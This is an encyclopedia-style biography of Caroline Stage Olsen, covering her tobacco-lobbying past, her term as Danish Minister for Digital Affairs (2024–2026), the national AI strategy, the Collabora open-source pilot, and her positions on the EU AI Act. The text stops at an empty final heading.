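# Caroline Stage Olsen: Danish digital minister (2024–2026) and member of the Folketing

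## Who is Caroline Stage Olsen, and how did she become a minister?

Caroline Stage Olsen, who signs as Caroline Stage, is a Danish politician and a member of the Folketing, Denmark's 179-seat parliament. She represents East Jutland for Moderaterne (the Moderates), a centrist party, and has been its spokesperson on defence and culture since 3 November 2026. She is better known as the former Minister for Digital Affairs, a post she held from 29 August 2024 to 3 June 2026. It covered the regulation of technology companies and parts of Danish policy on artificial intelligence. In the second half of 2025, during her term, Denmark held the presidency of the Council of the EU, and Danish ministers chaired most meetings of their European counterparts.

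Stage became a minister at 33, before she had ever sat in the Folketing, whereas most politicians win a seat first. She had worked for a tobacco company for more than six years, then for a political party, and then for about two months as an adviser to the foreign minister. She first won a seat in March 2026, almost nineteen months after taking office.

### City council and the tobacco industry

Stage studied at Copenhagen Business School, where she took a bachelor's degree in economics and business administration in 2013 and a master's in international marketing and management in 2015. She entered politics between the two. In January 2014, aged 23, she took a seat on Copenhagen City Council for Venstre, Denmark's large centre-right liberal party, and she kept it for six years. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, in *Caroline Stage Olsen*, her official biography, gave the dates of her posts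 before she became a minister:

| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| January 2014 – January 2020 | Member of Copenhagen City Council |
| January 2014 – December 2017 | Board member, Copenhagen Disability Council |
| June 2015 – December 2016 | Public affairs consultant, Dansk Standard |
| December 2016 – February 2023 | Government affairs manager, later senior manager, British American Tobacco |
| September 2019 – October 2020 | Board member, Tobaksproducenterne |
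| October 2020 – February 2023 | Chair, Tobaksproducenterne |
| February 2023 – July 2024 | Head of politics, Moderaterne |
| July – August 2024 | Special adviser, Ministry of Foreign Affairs |

Stage spent eighteen months in public affairs at Dansk Standard, handling contact with politicians and officials. Dansk Standard is the Danish body for technical standards, the specifications companies follow so that products are safe and compatible. Her work involved standards again a decade later, because companies need them to know in practice how to comply with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence.

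She was a lobbyist for British American Tobacco (BAT), one of the world's largest cigarette companies, handling its relations with governments in Denmark, Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands. In September 2019 she also joined the board of Tobaksproducenterne, the tobacco producers' association, and she became its chair thirteen months later. She left both organisations in February 2023 and went to work for Moderaterne the same month.

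For just over three years, Stage was both a city councillor and an employee of British American Tobacco, and during that period she was also Venstre's health spokesperson in Copenhagen. Jonas Juhler Hansen, a communications adviser, called this "a bizarre satire" on Twitter and set off a discussion on social media, which The Copenhagen Post covered in *Venstre politician slammed over possible conflict of interest*. The criticism had a concrete basis, because Stage was a member of the city's health and care administration, which decides, among other things, how Copenhagen campaigns against smoking, and she had opposed spending city money on nicotine patches.

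She replied that she had never tried to hide her employer. She had asked the administration to rule on her position. It found a conflict of interest, and after that she took no part in its discussions of tobacco. She defended having a job outside politics as "enormously important" for a part-time politician, and said she was "painfully aware" that she had to keep the two apart.

The ruling partly supports her critics, because she did have a conflict of interest whenever tobacco was on the agenda. It also supports her claim that she was open about the conflict, because she put the question to the people who could restrict her. But excluding her from certain discussions did not address Hansen's complaint that a tobacco lobbyist should not speak for a party on health at all, and she still held that role when the newspaper's article appeared. The dispute arose while she was a councillor, years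 before she became a minister.

### Moderaterne and the SVM government

Lars Løkke Rasmussen, a former prime minister, founded Moderaterne as a centrist party after leaving Venstre, which he had once led. Moderaterne won 16 seats at the general election of 1 November 2022, making it the third-largest party in the Folketing. In December it joined the Social Democrats and Venstre in a coalition, and Løkke Rasmussen became foreign minister. Danes call this coalition the SVM government, after the initials of its three parties. It was unusual because the Social Democrats and Venstre, the main parties of the centre-left and centre-right, normally compete to lead governments.

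Moderaterne was the smallest of the coalition partners and started with five ministers. As a new party, it had few experienced politicians to choose from. Mette Kierkgaard, who became its minister for the elderly, had no political experience before she entered parliament in 2022, according to DKNyt's *Hastig politisk karriere for Mette Kierkgaard*. By comparison, Stage was experienced, with six years on Copenhagen's city council.

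She was working for BAT at the time of the 2022 election and was not one of the 16 members who entered parliament that year. She entered the party through its staff, becoming head of politics in February 2023, two months after the government took office, and stayed for about a year and a half.

In July 2024 she moved to the foreign ministry as a special adviser to Løkke Rasmussen, the foreign minister and her party's leader. A special adviser is a civil servant whom a minister chooses personally to help with politics and the press, and who works only for that minister. The state's published list of special advisers and their pay, Medarbejder- og Kompetencestyrelsen's *Lønoversigt for særlige rådgivere pr. 2. juli 2024* (2024), shows Stage as one of three working for the foreign minister, with a salary of 1,161,997 kroner a year before pension. She held the post for less than two months.

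### The reshuffle of 29 August 2024

In late August 2024, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen, a Social Democrat, reorganised the government. The day before she presented the names, her government announced three new ministerial posts, for emergency preparedness, Denmark's green policy and European affairs. The European affairs post was created with Denmark's EU presidency in the second half of 2025 in mind, according to *Denmark creates three new ministers in govt reshuffle* (2024), an Associated Press report carried by The Pioneer. The number of ministers rose from 23 to 25, the most that any Danish government had had.

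The digital post became vacant when Frederiksen made Marie Bjerre of Venstre, the minister for digitalisation and for gender equality, the new Europe minister. Gender equality went to the environment minister, Magnus Heunicke, and digitalisation went to Stage. This moved the digital post from Venstre to Moderaterne, which now had six ministers.

DKNyt's *Fire nye ministre i rekordstor regering* called her appointment unexpected, unlike those of two established members of parliament who joined the government on the same day. The Local's *Denmark reveals identity of ministers in new specially-created posts* introduced her as a "spin doctor" for Løkke Rasmussen. The term, common in Denmark for special advisers, described her latest job accurately enough but did not cover her experience with the council, the standards body and the tobacco industry. Nothing in her earlier career had been specifically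 about digital policy, but she knew how companies and interest groups deal with government, and she had her party leader's confidence.

Stage did not need a seat in the Folketing to become a minister. Under the Danish constitution, the monarch appoints ministers on the prime minister's recommendation, and no rule requires them to be members of parliament. A majority of the Folketing can, however, force a minister out with a vote of no confidence. Without a seat, Stage had the right as a minister to attend and speak in the chamber, but she could not vote.

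Two of the four people who joined the government that day came from outside the Folketing, according to the prime minister's office's recommendation to the king (Statsministeriet, 2024). Sophie Hæstorp Andersen, the new minister for social affairs and housing, was lord mayor of Copenhagen, and Stage was a special adviser. Hæstorp Andersen had previously sat in parliament and won office in a large city, whereas Stage had held no elected office since January 2020.

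New ministers in Denmark also have to account for their other posts. In a letter to a Folketing committee on 4 September 2024, Frederiksen (2024) reported that all four new ministers had told her they had given up every position they held in public or private companies and institutions when they were appointed. The letter did not cover past positions such as Stage's work for the tobacco industry, which had ended eighteen months earlier.

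### Leave, election and departure

Stage went on maternity leave in January 2026. Christina Egelund, a party colleague who was minister for higher education and science, became acting minister for digital affairs on 20 January, as the Ministry of Digital Affairs announced in *The minister*. Stage remained minister during her leave. *Regeringen Mette Frederiksen II* (2026), the official order of cabinet members that the Prime Minister's Office issued on 3 February, still listed her as a minister, 24th of 25.

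Stage paused her leave to campaign in the general election of 24 March 2026, and won her first seat in the Folketing with 3,751 personal votes in East Jutland. (Danish voters can mark either a party or a candidate; personal votes are those for a candidate by name.) Computerworld wrongly wrote in June that she had been "re-elected". She told the Danish news outlet Altinget in October that she had not sat in the Folketing before, according to a report by the news agency Ritzau in B.T., *Tidligere moderat minister vender tilbage fra barselsorlov* (2026).

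Frederiksen handed in her government's resignation the day after the election. The parties took ten weeks to agree on a new government, and the old ministers stayed on as caretakers until then.

Stage probably went back to running her ministry in those months, but the evidence is indirect. Ritzau described her as having paused her leave from the post of minister and reported that she returned to leave in June. If she had paused it only to campaign, she could have resumed it in late March, soon after the vote. B.T. also captioned a photograph as showing her handing the ministry over to Egelund in June. That would be odd if Egelund had been in charge throughout, though departing ministers customarily hand over and Stage still held the title. Neither detail establishes that she took the work back from Egelund, or when.

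Her departure is better documented. On 3 June 2026 the king, on Frederiksen's recommendation, dismissed Stage and appointed a new centre-left government, again led by Frederiksen and again including Moderaterne. Statsministeriet (2026) announced these changes and said that the Ministry of Digital Affairs would close, with its work moving to the ministry of Egelund, the new minister for research, education and digital affairs. Stage objected to the merger.

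After falling from 16 seats to 14 at the election, Moderaterne went from six ministers to four. Løkke Rasmussen, Egelund and Jakob Engel-Schmidt stayed in government and Monika Rubin joined them, but Stage lost her post despite her new seat in the Folketing. Ministers still did not need a seat. Frederiksen's new environment minister, Maria Reumert Gjerding, had been president of Denmark's nature conservation society and was a former member of the Folketing. Personal votes do not seem to have decided who became a minister within Moderaterne either, as Egelund had stood in the same constituency as Stage and received 3,549, about two hundred fewer than she did.

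The seat kept Stage in politics after she was no longer a minister. She went back on leave in June, and Susan Kronborg sat in the Folketing as her substitute. Stage returned at the end of October and only then began ordinary parliamentary work, seven months after her election. Kronborg stayed on as the substitute for Egelund, who had taken leave from her seat while she was a minister.

When Moderaterne's parliamentary group distributed its responsibilities on 3 November, Stage became spokesperson for defence, replacing Charlotte Bagge, and for culture, replacing Frida Bruun (Ritzau in B.T., *Tidligere minister for Moderaterne bliver forsvarsordfører*, 2026). Neither post covered digital affairs, her field for almost two years. Ritzau considered both posts prominent, defence because of the war in Ukraine and culture because the parties were about to negotiate a new media agreement, in which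 Stage would take part.

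## What was she responsible for, and what did she do in Denmark?

In August 2024, Stage took over the ministry for digitalisation and gender equality, which the SVM government had created on 15 December 2022. Marie Bjerre had led it from the start, except for two weeks in late 2023 when Mia Wagner, also of Venstre, held the post. On Stage's first day, the ministry lost responsibility for gender equality, took over work from five other ministries and became the Ministry of Digital Affairs. It kept that form until it merged with the research and education ministry in June 2026.

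### A ministry assembled from other ministries

Most of the ministry formed in 2022 came from other ministries, according to Digitaliserings- og Ligestillingsministeriet's *Præsentation af § 25 på FFL23* (2023), a budget presentation for the Folketing. The finance ministry handed over public-sector digitalisation and the Agency for Digital Government, which runs many of the state's shared digital systems. The business ministry transferred its programmes to help companies go digital. Statistics Denmark came from the interior ministry and gender equality from the transport ministry.

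Laura Klitgaard, who chaired the engineers' union IDA, thought the result was too weak. She pointed out that Statens It, the state's shared IT supplier, had stayed in the finance ministry and the Centre for Cyber Security still belonged to the military intelligence service. According to Elektronikfokus' *IDA glæder sig over et mere modstandsdygtigt Danmark efter regeringsrokade*, she hoped the August 2024 reshuffle would finally bring together work that had been scattered across many authorities.

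It did so in part. The legal order of 29 August, Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse om ændring i forretningernes fordeling mellem ministrene* (2024), made these changes:

| Responsibility | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Digitalisation, including the secretariat of the public-sector AI taskforce | Finance | Digital Affairs |
| Regulation of technology companies, and supervision under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms | Business | Digital Affairs |
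| The civil registration system (CPR), which gives every resident a personal number | Interior and Health | Digital Affairs |
| Telecommunications, radio frequencies and masts | Climate and Energy | Digital Affairs |
| Social media and gaming | Culture | Digital Affairs |
| Gender equality | Digital Affairs | Environment |
| Digital information security | Digital Affairs | Societal security and preparedness (new) |

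Stage therefore had far more power over technology companies than Bjerre had. But she did not get everything that Klitgaard wanted in one place. She wrote to the Folketing's digital committee on 6 September that Statens It would not move. Cybersecurity went to the new preparedness ministry, and the business ministry kept the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms.

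Other ministers were also responsible for important parts of AI policy. The justice minister handled data protection and data ethics, and each minister handled IT in their own field, according to the Folketing's guide for committee members, *Velkommen til Udvalget for Digitalisering og It* (2024). The culture minister, Jakob Engel-Schmidt, was responsible for copyright and for the government's best-known proposal on deepfakes, which would use copyright law to protect people against AI-made imitations of their faces and voices.

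In a second letter, on 19 November, Stage told the committee where she had placed the new tasks. The AI taskforce and most technology regulation went to her own department, and supervision under the Digital Services Act went to the Agency for Digital Government. The transfer of cybersecurity was still under way. Hansen and Hammer, two officials at the state's financial management agency, explained that the reorganisation would first appear in the supplementary appropriations for 2025 and the budget for 2026. Until then, readers of the state budget could not see which minister controlled which money.

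### The AI strategy of December 2024

Stage launched the government's AI strategy in Copenhagen on 2 December 2024, three months after taking office, according to her official diary, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Åbenhedsordning* (2024). She built on earlier work. Every party in the Folketing had backed an agreement in February 2024 that set aside 62.5 million kroner for AI, as Elektronikfokus noted, and the taskforce at the centre of the strategy already existed.

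The strategy itself, Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Strategisk indsats for kunstig intelligens* (2024), rests on three principles:

1. Denmark should develop and use AI with citizens' fundamental rights at the centre and in line with Danish values.
2. Danish companies should be globally competitive, with the best possible conditions, including in the EU, for developing, using and selling responsible AI.
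3. Denmark should lead the world in using AI in the public sector, to free up labour, reduce administration and raise quality.

In the foreword, the government acknowledged risks but argued that society should worry more about doing too little than about doing slightly too much. In line with that priority, all four initiatives aim to spread AI or make it work better in Danish, though the advice centre would also study its failures.

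| Initiative | Who was to carry it out | New money, kroner |
|---|---|---|
| Taskforce to spread AI through the public sector | The government with the associations of municipalities (KL) and regions (Danske Regioner) | 30.6 million, 2025–2027 |
| Centre for AI in society | A new research centre, working with the universities' existing Pioneer Centre for AI | 20.7 million, 2024–2027, plus 30 million in research funds |
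| Platform for Danish language models | Danish Foundation Models, a partnership of three universities and the Alexandra Institute | 20.7 million, 2024–2027, plus 10 million in research funds |
| Free Danish text data | The state, starting with texts from the National Archives, the Royal Library and the Folketing | 21.1 million, 2024–2027 |

The centre was to be a single place where authorities and companies could get advice on using AI responsibly. Its researchers would also do independent work, including evaluating and monitoring generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. They would study, among other things, how to reduce errors and invented information in the AI's answers.

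The government wanted the language platform to be a secure place to train small, specialised models for limited tasks, such as in health care or answering citizens' questions, rather than a Danish rival to the large American models. It wanted companies and authorities to be able to use and adapt the small models for free.

The text data would support the same work. Most large language models come from American companies and learn mainly from English text, so they can be worse at handling Danish language and culture. The government planned to put Danish texts into a usable format, deal with copyright and personal information, and look into buying the rights to protected works. A separate agreement on entrepreneurship provided another 30 million kroner a year for opening up public data, and some of that money could go to texts. Foreign companies could use the data too, so it should improve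 the Danish in everyone's models but give Danish developers no particular advantage over the American companies whose dominance worried the government.

Together the four initiatives received about 133 million kroner, not counting the entrepreneurship money. That was little compared with what the state was already spending. In a 2024 survey, the ministry found that projects involving AI across 18 ministerial areas had more than a billion kroner in total.

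It is hard to measure how much of this Stage had delivered when she left office in June 2026, because the strategy did not specify when the centre would open, how many models the platform would have or how much text would be released, and its funding ran until the end of 2027. Of the initiatives, only the taskforce had to set itself a numerical target.

### The public-sector AI taskforce

The government had set up the taskforce with KL and Danske Regioner because municipalities and regions run most Danish welfare services, including schools, elderly care and hospitals, so a minister cannot simply install AI in them. The taskforce was meant to find systems that worked in one place and spread them to the rest, and to propose changes to laws, technology or organisation that stood in the way.

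Its first job was to draw up targets, including how many full-time positions' worth of work AI could free up by 2030. It would then choose the sectors to start with and propose specific systems. The strategy suggested several. In breast cancer screening, AI could replace one of the two specialists who examine each image. In home care, speech recognition could write up employees' notes. In building administration, AI could check whether an application was complete before a caseworker opened it.

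Stage had limited control over this work. Her department housed the secretariat, and Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Organisationsdiagram*, an organisation chart from November 2024, shows the taskforce as a unit there. But the money for putting systems into use would come from the annual agreements on municipal and regional finances, which the government negotiates with the two associations. Finance minister Nicolai Wammen, whose ministry had just given up the secretariat, still spoke for the taskforce when the strategy came out. He said the taskforce would look for large solutions that gave public employees more time for human contact.

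The parties also agreed that politicians should decide how to use the gains. This left open whether the hours saved would go back into care, as Wammen suggested, or be used to cut costs, and no one could tell which from the number of positions freed up.

### A Danish law to enforce the AI Act

Stage's most clearly completed piece of AI policy at home was the law designating the Danish authorities for the EU's AI Act. The Act applies directly in every EU country, but each country must choose the authorities that enforce it. Stage put forward the bill, L 154, in early 2025. The Folketing passed it on 8 May, and it took effect on 2 August, the EU's deadline for naming the authorities. The law gave the task to three existing bodies: the Agency for Digital Government, the Danish Data Protection Agency and the Danish Court Administration.

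The main choice was to use existing authorities instead of creating a new AI regulator. In an answer to the Folketing on 1 April 2025, the ministry argued that the AI Act encourages countries to build on the supervision they already have. It added that most member states planned to do the same. The Agency for Digital Government had learned this a week earlier at a meeting of the AI Board, where the national authorities coordinate. Companies benefit because they often know these supervisors already, but expertise in a new technology ends up in several places, which was Klitgaard's complaint about Danish digital policy in general.

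Stage carried the bill through, but she inherited part of its design. According to an earlier ministry answer, the government had made the Agency for Digital Government the coordinating supervisor and Denmark's contact point for the AI Act by June 2024, when Bjerre was still minister. It had not yet decided which other authorities would take part.

### The Collabora pilot

In June 2025, 38 of the ministry's employees began testing Collabora, an alternative to Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Collabora is open source, so anyone may inspect and reuse its code. The test brought the ministry more attention abroad than any of its other projects. Stage said the authorities had an obligation to ensure that their IT systems did not depend on a few large companies, and called the pilot a "concrete first step", according to cBrain's *Danish Ministry of Digital Affairs begins testing F2*.

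cBrain, a Danish software company, supplied F2, the system in which the ministry handled its cases and documents, and built Collabora into it. The test began on 19 June, and the ministry wanted to find out whether the software could meet its basic needs, as cBrain's *The Ministry of Digitalization launches a pilot project on digital sovereignty* (2025) explained.

Early news coverage exaggerated the project. The newspaper Politiken reported that the ministry would leave both Windows and Microsoft Office, then corrected the part about Windows, according to Windows Central's *Denmark will stick with Windows*. The corrected version still overstated the plan, which the ministry had described as a test from the beginning. Within days, the ministry told the Danish technology site Version2 that it had not decided to phase out Microsoft (Rudra, 2026, *Denmark's Collabora Pilot Was Never The Microsoft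 Replacement*). Stage had also said that the technology giants would not be thrown out overnight.

She could not have ordered a wider switch on her own, because Statens It remained under the finance minister and other ministers decided on IT in their own fields.

The testers soon found that some documents from other authorities opened blank, line spacing looked odd, and tracked changes, the marked edits in a shared text, were difficult to accept. These problems matter in a ministry, where officials exchange drafts all day. The engineering weekly Ingeniøren published the complaints in December 2025, after obtaining correspondence between the ministry and cBrain through a records request. The complaints covered the months up to an evaluation workshop in October. A cBrain manager called such faults normal in a pilot, and Ingeniøren reported on the same day that the ministry had decided to continue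 into 2026.

Computerworld's *Digitaliseringsministeriet har i al stilhed droppet stort anlagt forsøg med open source-alternativ* (2026) reported on 20 October 2026 that the ministry had quietly dropped the pilot. *Tok første skritt mot Microsoft-uavhengighet* (Olifent, 2026) reported that it had ended without a proper evaluation. So nobody had systematically established whether the faults were teething problems or reasons to stay with Microsoft.

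The ministry and the supplier gave different reasons for the end of the pilot. A ministry press officer told Ingeniøren that the calling of the general election had interrupted the project, that staff no longer used Collabora and that there were no plans to resume. Collabora blamed the June merger, which it said had left no organisation responsible for the pilot before anyone could finish the evaluation. It also said its engineers had fixed the faults that testers reported, at its own expense. Collabora has an interest in an explanation that does not blame its software, but without an evaluation the ministry has no finding against the software either.

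Stage and Egelund then disagreed publicly about who was responsible. On 27 October Egelund, by then the minister in charge, said on the radio programme P1 Morgen that the pilot had stopped under the previous government and that Stage had chosen not to continue it. Egelund said staff had apparently disliked the software. Stage rejected this on LinkedIn, writing that she had extended the project and that "nothing was scrapped with my approval", according to B.T.'s *Partikollega afviser ministers forklaring om droppet Microsoft-alternativ* (2026).

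The dates support parts of both accounts:

- **December 2025:** Ingeniøren reports that the pilot will continue into 2026. Stage is still running the ministry, which fits her statement that she extended it.
- **20 January 2026:** Egelund becomes acting minister during Stage's leave.
- **February 2026:** Frederiksen calls the election. By the ministry's account, this is what interrupts the pilot. The previous government is still in office, as Egelund said, but Egelund herself has been acting minister for weeks.
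- **3 June 2026:** Egelund takes over permanently and the ministry closes. By Collabora's account, this is what stops the pilot.

Stage may have resumed her duties during the spring, so the dates do not clear her completely. But they make it harder for Egelund to hold her predecessor solely responsible. None of the published accounts cites a written decision to end the pilot, and there may not have been one, since a test awaiting evaluation can lapse without a minister cancelling it. Egelund told P1 Morgen that she had not given up on making Denmark and Europe independent of American technology, and that this did not depend on a single pilot.

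### The argument over the merger

The two had already disagreed in June, when Egelund took over Stage's responsibilities. At the handover ceremony, Stage said it was wrong to turn an independent ministry into one part of a larger ministry's name. She said "Digitalisation is not a niche area" and argued that Denmark's future was at stake, according to Computerworld's *Caroline Stage kritiserer ministeriesammenlægning* (2026).

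Her objection was more about political weight than lost tasks. The new government split the food ministry's work among several ministers, but it moved all of the Ministry of Digital Affairs' work to Egelund, according to the royal resolution that Statsministeriet published. Denmark no longer had a minister responsible only for digital affairs.

Egelund disagreed, telling the broadcaster TV 2 that the merger made sense because the two fields overlapped politically and professionally. Her main example was artificial intelligence, which she placed between research and digitalisation and which students in higher education were already using every day.

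## What has she said about the benefits, risks and regulation of AI?

In a speech at the AI event CopenhAIgen on 7 October 2024, less than six weeks after taking office, Stage said misinformation, ethical dilemmas and geopolitical tensions were real concerns about AI, but she worried more that Denmark would act too slowly to seize the opportunities. The government ranked the dangers similarly in its AI strategy two months later.

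Over the following year she often accepted that a risk was real and then argued against the most restrictive response to it.

### The risks she discussed

Mette Thiesen of the Danish People's Party asked Stage to explain to the Folketing's digital committee whether she would ban DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that spread quickly in early 2025. Stage's speaking notes for the hearing on 12 March, *Digitaliseringsminister Caroline Stages talepapir* (2025), state that Chinese security law lets the authorities collect information from companies such as DeepSeek, and that the EU has not recognised China's protection of personal data as adequate. Statens It had already blocked the chatbot on its users' work computers, and the Folketing had banned it from the devices it issues.

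Stage said she would not download DeepSeek on her work or private phone, but that an outright ban would go too far. She noted that the model is open source and can run on a local machine without an internet connection, so people may be able to use it without risking sharing their data. That is a good argument against banning the model, but it does not apply to people who use the phone app, whose data, by her own account, could end up with the Chinese authorities.

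She spoke about misinformation on 23 April 2025 at a conference held by Lex, the Danish online encyclopedia. According to Lex's summary in *Troværdig viden i en AI-tidsalder* (2025), she contrasted looking things up in a printed encyclopedia with getting instant answers, often from AI and without sources. She wanted Danes to treat knowledge as a foundation of democracy, not a commodity. She praised a chatbot that Lex and Aarhus University were developing to draw on the encyclopedia's quality-checked articles. She said the future was bright if politicians set the right framework, but that they must not be naive.

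Stage said little about ethics. The Data Ethics Council, which advises on the use of data and new technology, had recommended that public authorities start with low-risk uses of generative AI. Stage agreed on 10 March 2025, in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 13. februar 2025* (2025). (The Danish title means "answer to a question from", followed by the member's name, party and the date of the question; her other written answers are titled the same way.) Bech-Nielsen, of the left-wing party SF, later asked which ethical principles the public-sector AI taskforce would follow. On 12 August, in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 19. juni 2025* (2025), Stage replied that authorities had to protect people's fundamental rights to keep their trust, but that the taskforce had not written its own ethical principles.

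The speeches and answers examined do not address advanced AI, loss of human control or existential risk. The ministry once answered a question about the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology overtakes human intelligence and its development becomes self-reinforcing. Stage's predecessor, Bjerre (2023), signed that answer, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Mona Juul (KF) stillet den 9. november 2023*, almost nine months before Stage took office, so it is not evidence of her view.

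### Growth, public services and jobs

Stage's economic case for AI began with Europe's weak position. In autumn 2024 Alexander Ryle of Liberal Alliance, a free-market party, asked her about a report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Ryle complained that Ireland's data protection authority, under pressure from its European counterparts, had slowed the training of some AI models in the EU, while Britain had quickly allowed it.

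Stage agreed with much of this on 6 November, in *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA) stillet den 11. oktober 2024* (2024). She wrote that China and the United States were ahead, and that Denmark's competitiveness and welfare both depended heavily on using AI's potential. She also wrote that companies must be able to train models in the EU, and that access to European data was important for that. She did not comment on the specific complaint, which concerned the actions of the data protection authorities and fell within the justice minister's field.

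A year later she made the case in more practical terms in *Caroline Stage Olsens tale ved SMVdanmarks Christiansborgmøde* (2025), a speech to an association of small companies on 22 October. She compared paperwork to a lawn that politicians mow whenever it gets too long, each time with the mower set a little higher. Removing rules alone had not been enough, so she proposed simpler public IT systems, AI to do manual work and better reuse of data. Her example was employees who look up figures in their company's payroll system and type them by hand into the public system for claiming back sick pay.

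In the same speech she argued that the public sector had little choice but to use technology better. An ageing population and a less secure world both required more resources, she said, while the workforce was already close to fully employed. This argument explains her emphasis on moving quickly, but it depends on AI saving employees' time.

In a debate at Aarhus University in spring 2025, she said that AI might take over some administrative tasks, but that demand would grow for people who could use and develop it. "It takes human intelligence to harness the artificial," she told the audience, and she suggested that a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics might be a good choice. The university's newspaper, Omnibus, covered the debate in *Minister for Digital Government at AU*.

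Several academics thought the government was making that harder, because it had agreed a reform that shortened some master's degrees and reduced the number of places. Jacob Linaa Jensen, an associate professor in media studies, said Denmark was the only country he knew of that was cutting back on education. Stage replied that the reform was a compromise between parties, was also meant to provide more intensive teaching, and supported lifelong learning. Kaj Grønbæk, head of the computer science department, was not persuaded. He said Denmark should not cut master's programmes when China had such a huge number of technical graduates.

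Stage was defending Egelund's reform. More intensive teaching could improve each graduate's skills, and lifelong learning could help people who already have jobs. But neither resolves the objection that Denmark would train fewer specialists at the most advanced level just as Stage expected demand for them to rise.

### Dependence on foreign technology companies

At the Lex conference, Stage said Danes had spent 25 years getting used to a free internet and had left access to knowledge to international technology giants without asking enough critical questions. She said Denmark now had to break that dependence. She called for public investment in data and Danish technology, but said the Danish alternatives also needed a strong business case.

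In Aarhus, Anja Bechmann, a professor of media studies, pointed out that American companies dominated everything from cloud services to social media and said Europe needed stronger infrastructure of its own. Stage said Europe needed its own social media platform, but that it should be commercial and not "European state-run media". She said public authorities, the media and politicians would all have to support it.

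She took a different position on infrastructure that society depends on. When Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, director of the research centre DIREC, called for urgent investment in digital infrastructure for security reasons, she answered that some things were too important to leave to private companies. The two positions are compatible if a social network does not count as critical infrastructure, but Omnibus did not report how she would decide what does. She also left open how a commercial European platform would draw users from the American ones. She acknowledged part of the problem when she asked which model Europe wanted if it disliked the American one and did not want a subsidised one.

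On 20 October 2025, while her ministry was testing an alternative to Microsoft Office, she summed up her position as "innovation, not isolation" in *Caroline Stage Olsens tale ved telebranchens årsmøde* (2025), a speech to the telecommunications industry. She said Denmark should depend less on the technology giants, but should not ban or phase out products just because they were American. To her, digital sovereignty meant that authorities, companies and citizens controlled their own data and could choose or reject different suppliers.

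This is a modest definition of sovereignty, because a ministry could meet it and still buy American software, as long as it could realistically stop. It also explains how she could want both less dependence and fewer rules. She told the same audience that Europe needed better conditions for investment in cloud services, AI and telecommunications, and that Draghi was right to want the EU's rules tidied up.

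### How the AI Act works

Most of the argument over regulation concerned the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Most of the duties in the Act depend on what people use an AI system for, and they become stricter as the possible harm increases.

| Level of risk | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment | Banned since February 2025 |
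| High | Sorting job applications or assessing who can get credit | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | Chatbots and deepfakes | People must be told that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal | Spam filters | No specific duties |

The same software can therefore fall under different rules. Few duties apply to a language model that suggests wording for an email, but a company that builds the same model into a system for rejecting job applicants has to meet the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

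Those requirements are general. For example, a high-risk AI system must be accurate enough for its purpose, but the Act does not give a figure. Standards fill in the technical detail, and a company that follows the official ones is legally presumed to meet the requirements they cover. Without them, a company has to work out for itself what is sufficient and risks getting it wrong. As of spring 2025, most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026.

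### Her answers on the AI Act in May 2025

Jeppe Søe, an independent member of the Folketing, asked in April 2025 whether the EU should pause the Act. He wrote that no other region had copied the EU's model, that many AI products now reached Europe later than the rest of the world, and that 60 large European companies, including the drugmaker Novo, had called for simpler rules.

On 9 May, Stage answered in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Jeppe Søe (UFG) stillet den 4. april 2025* (2025) that she supported the Act's structure and principles, and that safe, trustworthy AI could become a competitive advantage for European companies. She also wanted the European Commission to include the Act in its "fitness check", a review of whether it could simplify the EU's digital rules. She said the EU should generally concentrate on applying and enforcing existing laws before proposing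 new ones. In a second answer to Søe that day, she wrote that common rules gave companies and citizens necessary certainty, but that the EU had to be flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

Ryle pressed her harder, quoting her statement from November that welfare depended on using AI. He then listed three criticisms from the European debate: that the EU had passed the Act too hastily, that it overlapped with other laws, and that it was already out of date because it regulated the technology instead of the risk. He cited Siemens, the German industrial company, which had called, in The Economist, for a moratorium on the EU's AI rules. He asked whether she would consider fundamental changes to parts of the Act before it took effect.

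Her reply of 21 May, *Svar på spørgsmål fra Alexander Ryle (LA) stillet den 25. april 2025* (2025), is her fullest defence of the Act in these exchanges. She agreed that the EU should keep evaluating its digital rules so that they did not create unnecessary barriers. But she saw no need to change the Act's basic principles, because it was based on risk and regulated certain uses of AI rather than the technology itself. This approach had been a main Danish priority in the negotiations.

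That is true of most of the Act, including the high-risk duties that worried industrial companies. But Ryle's criticism has some basis, because the Act also regulates general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. However customers use these models, their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce wider risks. Stage's short reply did not mention this exception.

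She then argued that responsible AI that people trusted would spread more widely and quickly, so the rules could strengthen competitiveness. This is plausible for a hospital or bank that hesitates to buy a system it cannot check, but she offered no evidence of how large the effect was. Her argument also concerns demand for AI, while Søe and Siemens were worried about supply, specifically about companies launching products late in Europe or spending money on compliance instead of development. Greater customer trust would offset those costs only if it brought in enough extra business.

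She was open to adjusting the rules if they overlapped with other laws or became too burdensome to implement, and to postponing the date they took effect if the standards were not ready in time. But she rejected a moratorium because she thought it would create more uncertainty and that companies needed clear, common rules to invest with confidence.

Stage's distinction between a delay and a moratorium is sound in that it affects how companies can prepare, even though the duties do not yet apply in either case. If lawmakers are only waiting for standards, the requirements stay the same and a company can prepare for them. If lawmakers stop the rules to reconsider them, it may spend money preparing for requirements that later disappear. But Stage's own offer also left companies unsure of the date, because they could not know whether the standards would be late or how long any delay would last.

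She was more willing to simplify the rules than to compromise on their principles. By July 2025, as the campaign to delay the AI Act grew, she was telling Euronews that there were "no sacred cows" among the EU's digital rules (Kroet, 2025, *EU should simplify its AI Act and digital rulebook, says Danish minister*). This was a smaller change than it sounded, because she had told Søe in May that she expected the review to cover the AI Act.

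### Savings from public-sector AI

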